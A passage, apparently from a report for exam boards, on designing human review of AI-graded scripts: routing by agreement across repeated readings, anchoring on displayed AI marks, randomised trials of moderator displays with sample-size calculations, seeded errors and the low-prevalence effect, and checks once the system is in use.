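People may also respond differently to the AI's mark if they see it only sometimes. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had people make personal finance decisions with an AI that advised on all of them or only some. People who considered themselves experts were more likely to accept the advice when it was selective, apparently because they had less advice to reconcile with their own views. Selective advice tended to make people who rated their expertise low less likely to accept it.

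Moderators probably see themselves as experts, so they might take AI marks more seriously if they saw them only occasionally. But the advice in that experiment was always sound, so accepting more of it could only help. The AI also withheld advice at random, whereas a moderator who sees the AI's mark only after a disagreement may experience it as a correction.

### Agreement as a signal the moderator never sees

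A marking system can use agreement across repeated readings to choose which scripts go to a moderator, without showing the moderator how many readings agreed. This use, called routing, avoids two of the problems with displaying the count, because nobody can mistake "5 of 5" for a panel's verdict and a low count can't make a moderator suspicious of a correct mark.

Suppose an AI grader marks 1,000 scripts and gets 100 wrong (the numbers are invented):

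| Agreement | Scripts | Wrong marks | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| Low | 200 | 60 | 30% |

If moderators review only the 200 scripts with low agreement, they can find up to 60 errors, whereas a random 200 scripts would contain about 20. But they will miss the other 40 errors, and won't learn that they exist, because nobody looks at the scripts that contain them.

The board can therefore add a random tenth of the high-agreement scripts. Those 80 will contain about 4 errors, which suggests an error rate of 5%, or about 40 errors among the 800. But the true total could plausibly be anything from a dozen to nearly 100. About one sample in five would contain 2 errors or fewer, so the estimated error rate would be half the true rate or less. Ten exam sessions with the same AI grader would provide 800 sampled scripts and a much more precise estimate.

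Moderators who check the sample should not see the AI's mark. If they miss half of the errors when the mark is visible, they will find about 2 of the 4, and the board will estimate 20 errors instead of 40. It also makes sense to mix the 80 scripts in with the 200, so that moderators can't tell which are supposed to be doubtful. About 23% of the combined marks would be wrong, so moderators would see errors often enough to stay alert.

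#### SURE: routing with simulated review

Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, tested routing on real student work. Their method, SURE, works as follows:

1. An AI grader reads each answer 20 times.
2. The most common mark becomes the proposed mark, and the share of readings that gave it becomes the certainty.
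3. If the certainty is below a threshold, the answer goes to a person.
4. That person's mark replaces the AI's.

The data came from 46 students who answered 130 questions across five assignments on a programming course for psychologists in Amsterdam. Each answer earned between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.25. Three or four of the researchers marked every answer, and the mark most of them gave became the reference. The researchers used the first assignment to choose the threshold, 0.7, and applied it unchanged to the other four.

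On those four assignments, SURE worked best when it combined the readings of three small OpenAI models. The final marks were right about 93% of the time, within the range of the individual human graders (91% to 95%). Between 85% and 91% of students' assignment grades fell within the range the human graders gave, compared with 26% to 56% before review. Reviewers would have spent 26% to 58% less time than if they had marked everything. With a single model, the same threshold missed many errors because the model often repeated its wrong marks.

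A further test used larger models, with seven readings from each. The table gives results for students' overall grades on the same four assignments:

| AI grader | Grades in the human range before review | After review | Marking time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 87% | about 93% |
| Llama 3.3 | 17% | 39% | about 85% |
| Codestral | 0% | 13% | about 50% |
| All three combined | 24% | 96% | about 40% |

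Llama 3.3 shows how routing can fail. Its repeated readings agreed so often that little of its work went to a person, and most grades stayed outside the human range. The 85% saving is misleading without that error rate. Combining the models gave the best grades because the weaker ones disagreed with GPT-5, and those disagreements sent much more work to people. Korthals and colleagues suggest that large reasoning models might remove the need for human review. The case for that would have to rest on the models' accuracy, since a very consistent model produces few disagreements to trigger a review.

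No moderators reviewed the AI's marks in this study. The researchers had already marked every answer, and the computer replaced each doubtful AI mark with one of theirs, picked at random. SURE therefore tests which answers to send to a person, but it does not test a display or show what moderators would do when they can see the AI's mark.

The simulation also favours the reviewers, because their own marks defined the right answer. Three people marked each of the second, third and fourth assignments. If two of them agreed, their mark was the reference, and if all three differed, all three marks counted as correct. A human mark picked at random would therefore be "right" at least two thirds of the time, whatever the quality of the marking. Real reviewers would also get mostly awkward answers.

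#### Sending answers to a person when there is no consensus

Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, used the same idea with ten readings by a downloadable model, Qwen 2.5, on short science answers. The system kept a mark only if enough readings agreed, and otherwise referred the answer to a person. They raised the required share from 55% to 95%:

| | Answers the AI keeps | Accuracy on those |
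|---|---|---|
| Two categories, loosest rule | 98.2% | 77.4% |
| Two categories, strictest rule | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Five categories, loosest rule | 92.8% | 59.3% |
| Five categories, strictest rule | 54.0% | 64.1% |

Accuracy rose each time, but with five categories the gain was small for the amount of human marking required. Under the strictest rule, people would have to mark 46% of the answers, and 36% of the AI's remaining marks would still be wrong. About 47% of the marks that the stricter rule removed were wrong, not much worse than those it kept. The signal was better with two categories, where about 48% of the removed marks were wrong, against 19% of the rest. No people marked the referred answers in this study either.

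A board can't assume that its own AI grader has a threshold of disagreement between readings that reliably signals a marking error. In *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments* (2026), Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues looked for such a threshold while using GPT-5.1 in two mathematics courses in Brussels. They calculated several measures of disagreement across five readings, but none reliably separated real marking errors from harmless variation, so they had a person review every answer.

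### Weighing time against independence

In the Brussels courses, students took short handwritten tests. Graders received the five AI marks, a flag for disagreement, the AI's reasons and a provisional mark, which was the highest of the five. The researchers chose the highest to protect students from accidental harshness, but any anchoring on it pulls marks upwards.

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues timed six experienced graders with and without the AI's provisional mark and reasons. AI help cut marking time by 23.3% on average (95% confidence interval 1.1% to 40.5%), though the paper's introduction gives 16%. Individual results ranged from 42% faster to 32% slower, and the two graders who were slower with the AI used it before they had marked by hand. The comparison may understate the time saved, because the manual marking was done on screen and needed no paper handling.

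The saving came with signs of anchoring. When graders could see the AI's mark, the typical gap between their marks and the AI's shrank, but the average gap stayed about the same because of a few large disagreements. The researchers describe the AI's mark as a stabilising reference. However, the study had no independent reference mark, so it cannot show whether the graders moved towards better marks or only towards the AI's.

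The same tension arose in a trial by Jisc, which supports technology in UK colleges and universities. Participating institutions could use AI for marking and feedback as long as a person kept oversight. According to Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026), educators risked being steered by the AI's feedback, or only scanning it before clicking "next". They were using AI to reduce their workload, and thoroughly checking both the student's work and the feedback would defeat that purpose.

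Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking 'complex', trial finds* (2026) concluded from this that AI marking may save no time in the long run. Jisc is more hopeful and recommends "dual marking", in which the educator makes notes on the work before seeing the AI's feedback, and the AI then checks the criteria and writes up the details. Neither account gives timings, so the trial identifies a plausible problem without measuring it. Tom Moule of Jisc told Times Higher Education that the gain may be richer feedback for the same effort, which is more useful to a university tutor than to an exam board that needs only a mark.

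The routing example shows what is at stake. Suppose a full marking takes 4 minutes for a high-agreement script and 6 for a low-agreement one, so that marking all 1,000 by hand takes 73 hours. If the Brussels saving carried over, the options would be:

| Design | Hours | Saving | Scripts nobody looks at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators see the AI's mark first on every script | 56 | 23% | 0 |
| Moderators mark 280 scripts without the AI's mark and skip the rest | 25 | 65% | 720 |
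| Moderators mark those 280 without the AI's mark and see it first on the other 720 | 62 | 15% | 0 |

The second design is the quickest and gives the doubtful scripts an independent mark, but about 36 errors would go out unchecked. For qualifications that Ofqual regulates, it would also make AI the sole marker of 720 scripts, which the rules forbid. The third design has a person look at every script and takes little more time than the first. Based on the confidence interval from Brussels, it could save anywhere from about 1% to 27%. Checking the 720 scripts could also make their marks worse, because at an error rate of 5%, review improves marks only if its likelihood ratio is above 19.

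A board that cares more about accuracy than about time can have a person mark every script first, use the AI as the second marker, and send large differences to a senior examiner. This saves no marking time and adds the work of settling the differences, but it gives every script two separate marks.

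## Running a fair comparison and checking the design in use

No published study appears to have compared the effects of showing graders the mark, the reasons or the agreement count. An exam board could run that comparison with a couple of hundred moderators and scripts from an exam it has already marked.

### Setting up the trial

The board assigns each moderator at random to one of five screens:

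| Group | AI mark | Stated reasons | Agreement across readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – |
| 2 | shown | – | – |
| 3 | shown | shown | – |
| 4 | shown | – | shown |
| 5 | shown | shown | shown |

Moderators don't choose their own display, because the most careful ones might all pick the one with reasons and make it look better than it is. All five groups review the same scripts, and Groups 2 to 5 see the same AI marks. Everyone gets the same training, pay and information about the AI grader's accuracy. Any difference between the groups then comes from the display or from chance.

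Group 1 marks the scripts without any AI output, which shows how accurate the moderators are on their own. This group has no AI mark to overturn, so the board has to compare it with the others on final marks. It should do this separately for scripts the AI grader got right and scripts it got wrong. For the other four groups, the board can also calculate the catch rate and the false overturn rate.

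Senior examiners set the reference marks without seeing the AI grader's output. For live exams, they also agree a tolerance around each definitive mark, according to Ofqual's *Exam marking how technology is improving the quality of marking* (2018). The board can use the same tolerance to decide which AI marks count as wrong.

### Choosing the errors

The best source of wrong marks for the comparison is the AI grader. If it is wrong on 10% of answers, it will make about 200 errors on a bank of 2,000 answers with reference marks, and each error will come with the reasons and agreement count the system produced. Staff could instead change a correct 4 to a 3 and ask the model to justify it, but the invented reasons might be more or less convincing than the real ones.

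Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, used a simulated AI because the cases a real model gets wrong may differ systematically from those it gets right. Simulating errors helps researchers isolate their effect. But a board wants to know how moderators cope with the awkward scripts its AI grader gets wrong, so its trial should use the grader's real errors.

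A random selection of errors might include few of the cases where the displays should differ most. The board should therefore make sure that it has enough of each of these:

| AI mark | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Too harsh, with a reason that quotes the line at fault | Whether a checkable reason leads moderators to the error |
| Too lenient, with the reason "method and answer are correct" | Whether a reason that overlooks the error hides it |
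| Wrong, with fluent reasons and 5 of 5 readings agreeing | Whether two reassuring signals stop moderators from reading the answer |
| Wrong, with 3 of 5 readings agreeing | Whether a low count leads to a correction |
| Wrong by enough to change the grade | Whether moderators catch the errors that matter most to students |
| Right, with 3 of 5 readings agreeing | Whether a low count leads moderators to spoil a good mark |
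| Right, with a false reason | Whether moderators reject the mark along with the reason |

AI marking may be too harsh on some scripts and too lenient on others. OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, a report from a Cambridge-led project on psychology essays, found that every AI system it tested gave middling marks too readily. On average, an essay that human markers had given 75 got several marks fewer from the AI, and one they had given 50 got several more. A trial that included only harsh errors would show whether moderators raise marks that are too low on the best essays, but not whether they notice marks that are too high on the weakest.

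Because the board has chosen the mix of errors in the trial, it should report the catch rate for each type. Suppose moderators with one display catch 40% of the errors on which all readings agree and 70% of the rest. If the trial has equal numbers of both, they catch 55% overall. If two thirds of the AI grader's errors in normal use are of the first type, the same moderators would catch 50%.

### How many moderators the trial needs

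Suppose moderators catch 50% of wrong marks with one display and 60% with another. The board needs enough decisions to tell this difference from luck, and two conventions define "enough". *Power* is the chance that the trial detects a difference of this size if it exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The *5% level* means that if the displays were equally good, the trial would wrongly report a difference only 5% of the time. The number of wrong marks that each group must review is then

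(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much individual decisions vary by chance. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the displays, so detecting a gap of 5 points instead of 10 takes about four times as many wrong marks.

The assumed 50% may be optimistic. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. A catch rate that low would barely change the size of the trial, since distinguishing 30% from 40% takes about 353 wrong marks per group.

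#### Allowing for differences between moderators

The formula treats every decision as independent, as if 384 different people had each reviewed one wrong mark. But a careful moderator tends to catch many errors and a hurried one few, so 20 decisions by the same person contain less information than 20 decisions by different people. The *intraclass correlation* measures how alike the same moderator's decisions are. It is 0 if moderators differ only by luck, and 1 if each catches either every error or none. At 0.05, moderators' true catch rates have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points.

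If each moderator reviews 20 wrong marks, the required number goes up by a factor of

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95.

Each group now needs about 749 wrong marks. At 20 per moderator, that takes 38 moderators per group, or 190 across the five groups. The 0.05 is a guess, and the board should check it in a pilot. If it were 0.15, each group would need 74 moderators.

If 10% of the AI marks were wrong, as in normal use, each group would have to review about 7,500 answers to see 749 errors. That is 200 answers per moderator, or 13 hours' work at 4 minutes per answer. *Seeding* the trial with extra wrong marks, so that 20% are wrong, halves the work.

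#### False overturns need a larger trial

If 100 of 1,000 scripts are marked wrongly, raising the catch rate from 50% to 60% catches 10 more errors, but raising the false overturn rate from 2% to 4% overturns 18 more correct marks. The trial must therefore be able to detect a difference of 2 percentage points in false overturns.

This takes about 1,137 right marks per group if decisions are independent. With 80 right marks per moderator and the same intraclass correlation, the multiplier is 4.95, and each group needs 71 moderators instead of 38. Giving each moderator more scripts hardly helps, because the extra decisions come from the same people. The trial that Goulas and colleagues registered uses many people for a short time instead, with 500 teachers planned per group and a nine-minute survey. That design gives more information per decision, but it can't show what happens after three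 hours of moderating.

The board can avoid recruiting more people by combining groups. Groups 3 and 5 see reasons and Groups 2 and 4 do not, so the board can test the effect of reasons by comparing 76 moderators with 76 others. It can test the effect of the count the same way, by comparing Groups 4 and 5 with Groups 2 and 3. These comparisons measure average effects, though, so they could hide a case where reasons help on their own but do harm beside a "5 of 5". Detecting a difference like this takes about four times as many moderators as detecting an average effect of the same size.

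The trial also needs a variety of scripts. If every moderator reviewed the same 20 wrong marks, the trial would show only which display worked best on those 20. The board could divide its 200 wrong marks into ten sets of 20 and give each set to about four moderators in every group.

The comparison would need fewer moderators if each one used several displays in turn, as in the Singapore study. But a moderator who discovers from the displayed reasons that the AI grader misreads units will keep checking units after switching to a display without reasons.

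### Whether seeded errors make moderators look too good

The main objection to seeding is that people miss more errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated this *prevalence effect* with simulated baggage screening in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people in such a task missed targets four times as often when 1% of the bags contained one as when 50% did. A trial in which 20% of the AI marks are wrong may therefore overestimate the share of errors moderators will catch when only 5% are wrong.

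This effect can matter even when errors are more common than weapons in luggage. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. They missed a larger share of the Ts when 10% of the displays contained one than when 50% did. The researchers regularly asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task, and in most analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the effect. If moderators' minds wander too, a half-hour trial will miss much of the problem, so trial sessions should last as long as real ones.

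The experiment by Matzen and colleagues is closer to moderation because participants checked an AI's work. The AI drew a box around what it identified as a T, and 208 participants decided whether the image really contained one. In some images without a T, the AI boxed an L, an error participants could see by looking inside the box. Nearly everyone caught this error when the AI was right half the time, but significantly fewer did when it was right 95% of the time. The evidence is limited because each participant in the 95% group saw only two such errors. Another experiment, with an AI that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, found a similar trend, but it was not statistically significant.

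When errors are rare, moderators may also overturn fewer correct marks. Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that people searching for rare targets usually miss more of them but also report fewer that aren't there. If moderators in normal use caught 35% of errors instead of 50%, but wrongly changed 2% of correct marks instead of 4%, the likelihood ratio of an overturn would rise from 12.5 to 17.5, making each overturn stronger evidence that the original mark was wrong.

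#### Replies to the objection

One reply is that the trial compares displays, and all the groups see the same share of wrong marks. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* defends its design in this way. It warns against treating its correction rates as estimates for ordinary screening, but argues that comparisons between groups remain valid.

This reply works only if the rarity of errors affects every display equally, and it may not. Moderators who see "5 of 5" beside nearly every script, and hardly ever find an error there, could stop reading sooner than moderators who see only the mark.

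Once the board has a preferred display, it can test this directly by giving two groups of moderators that display, one with scripts in which 20% of the marks are wrong and the other with scripts in which 5% are. If each moderator reviews 200 answers and the intraclass correlation is again 0.05, about 25 moderators per group would be enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 45%.

A test with frequent AI errors can still reveal a bad display, because the errors do not make people vigilant enough to compensate for it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review from October 2026, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. After ten correct suggestions, 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Even very experienced radiologists rated only 45.5% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3%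 when it was right. If people do badly with a display when errors are this frequent, they are unlikely to do better when errors are rare.

#### Seeding live work

The board can also keep seeding errors after the trial, so that moderators see them more often in real work. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons into scans of passengers' bags and telling the screener afterwards. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on letter searches. They mixed in extra displays that always contained a target, and gave people feedback on those displays. In one of their experiments, people found 75.6% of the real targets with the extra displays and 68.0% without them, and false alarms did not rise significantly.

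The benefit did not carry over to targets absent from the extra displays. When people searched for both Ts and Os but the extra displays contained only one of the letters, they got no better at finding the other. If the same is true of marking, seeds with missing units will not help moderators notice a misread graph, so the board needs seeds for every kind of error it knows about.

Other results are less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier version of the method, which used bursts of frequent targets, also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people screen.

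### Checks once the design is in use

Exam boards in England already act on the results of seeding in live marking. According to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), an examiner whose mark for a seed is far from the definitive mark may have to stop and retrain, and the board may recheck that examiner's earlier work. WJEC's *Marking of examination scripts* describes a process in which examiners mark eight seeds per question, and the board can permanently exclude them from questions they mark badly.

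Seeds for moderators have to work differently, because each one must show an AI mark on the same screen used for every other script, and that mark must be wrong in some seeds and right in others. Seeds usually contain a real student's answer, so the software must record the definitive mark for that student whatever the moderator decides.

Eight seeds are too few to judge one moderator's catch rate. A moderator who catches half of all errors will still catch two or fewer out of eight about one time in seven. The results are more useful when the board pools them across moderators and breaks them down by display, question and type of error.

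Software can collect most of the other signs automatically:

| Check | What failure looks like | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded wrong marks | Moderators catch fewer as the season goes on, or far fewer when all the readings agree | The later seeds are harder |
| Seeded right marks | Moderators change many of them when agreement is low | The reference marks are doubtful |
| Overturns by direction | Nearly all changes raise the mark | The AI grader is nearly always too harsh |
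| Overturns by agreement level | Moderators change almost no unanimous marks | Unanimous marks on this question are nearly always right |
| Review time | Moderators accept essays faster than anyone could read them | The answers are blank or very short |
| Appeals | Senior examiners often change marks that a moderator had confirmed | One line of the mark scheme is unclear |

The random sample that people mark without seeing the AI's mark, which the board also needs for routing, helps the board choose between these explanations. Suppose the board estimates from it that 1,000 AI marks include 50 that are too harsh and 50 that are too lenient. Moderators raise 45 marks and lower 5. Lowering 5 marks can correct at most 5 lenient errors, so at least 45 remain, which the total of 50 changes doesn't show. The moderators may be reluctant to take marks away from students, or the AI grader may give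 reasons only for the marks it withheld.

Overturns by agreement level can be read in the same way. If the sample shows that 8% of unanimous marks are wrong and moderators change only 0.5% of all unanimous marks, they are missing nearly all of the errors. If moderators change half of the low-agreement marks, and seeds show that they change right and wrong ones equally often, they are treating low agreement as proof of an error.

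A very short review time shows that a moderator did not read an answer, but a long one is not proof of reading. In the study by Dewis and colleagues, people took longer over displays without a target when their minds were wandering. The board can learn most from review times by comparing them across agreement levels. If moderators spend four minutes on an essay with a low count and 40 seconds on one of the same length marked "5 of 5", they are probably using the count instead of reading.

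Appeals are the weakest check. Students have little reason to challenge a mark that is too high, and those just below a grade boundary have the most to gain from an appeal. Appeals therefore reveal some marks that are too harsh but almost none that are too lenient, so a low number of appeals is not evidence of good marking. They also arrive after the results are out.

When an appeal comes in, the senior examiner should first mark the work without seeing the AI's mark, its reasons or the moderator's decision. Otherwise the examiner could be anchored as the moderator was and miss the same error. OPRAISE warns that people may not easily catch AI mistakes, and that universities may have to revise their appeals processes for any use of AI in assessment.

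### Repeating the test for each place and each model

It is risky for a board to rely on results from elsewhere instead of running its own trial, because agreement between AI and human marks can differ widely between universities. OPRAISE combined the marks that Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave to 761 undergraduate psychology essays from three universities. The combined mark fell in the same degree class as the human mark for 63% of essays at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan.

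The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* suggests that this is partly because the range of marks differed. The range was narrowest at Cambridge, where students had written every essay in an exam hall, and widest at Manchester Metropolitan, where all the essays were coursework. The human marks were the ones students had received in the normal way, not marks from a blind panel, so inconsistent human marking may account for some of the mismatch with the AI's marks.

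Agreement across repeated readings would not have revealed that the AI's accuracy differed between universities. When the team had each model re-mark 100 of the essays over five days, Gemini gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. Moderators at all three universities would probably have seen similarly high agreement, although the AI put nearly two thirds of essays in the right class at one university and about one third at another. A label such as "marks like this are right 63% of the time" would have been roughly true in Cambridge but badly wrong in Manchester.

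The instructions given to the model do not transfer reliably either. In *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues tried 27 prompts with each of the same three models on 153 of the essays. The best combination of model and prompt differed between universities, and at every university the worst was less accurate than giving each essay the average mark. The researchers chose and judged the combinations on the same essays, about 50 per university, so the gap between best and worst is probably exaggerated.

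The same problem arises within a single exam board when it sets new questions. Williamson cites Schneider and colleagues, who recommend checking an AI grader on the actual questions in each exam but admit that the human marking needed for this would significantly reduce the benefit of using the grader. Boards in England rarely reuse or pre-test their questions, so they would have to do this check after students sit the exam and before moderators see any AI marks.

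A change of model calls for another round, because it can alter how many errors the AI grader makes, which kinds it makes and how persuasively it explains them. OPRAISE says that its figures are accurate only for the models it tested, and that later ones could soon be good enough. A better model also needs testing, since review can make marks worse once errors are rare. The board doesn't have to repeat the whole trial each time:

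1. Run the new model several times on a bank of answers with reference marks, including some from the latest exam. The board should keep the bank private so that no provider can train a model on it.
2. Compare the error rate, the balance of harsh and lenient errors and the error rate at each level of agreement with the old model's.
3. If any of these has changed noticeably, test moderators again with the current display and the bare mark, using the new model's own errors and reasons.

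These checks depend on people who can still mark without AI. OPRAISE points out that once a university has moved its staff and money elsewhere, it may struggle to keep collecting good human marks or to return to human marking. A board that wants to continue checking its moderators must therefore keep paying some examiners to mark scripts from scratch, even in years when the AI grader seems to be doing well.
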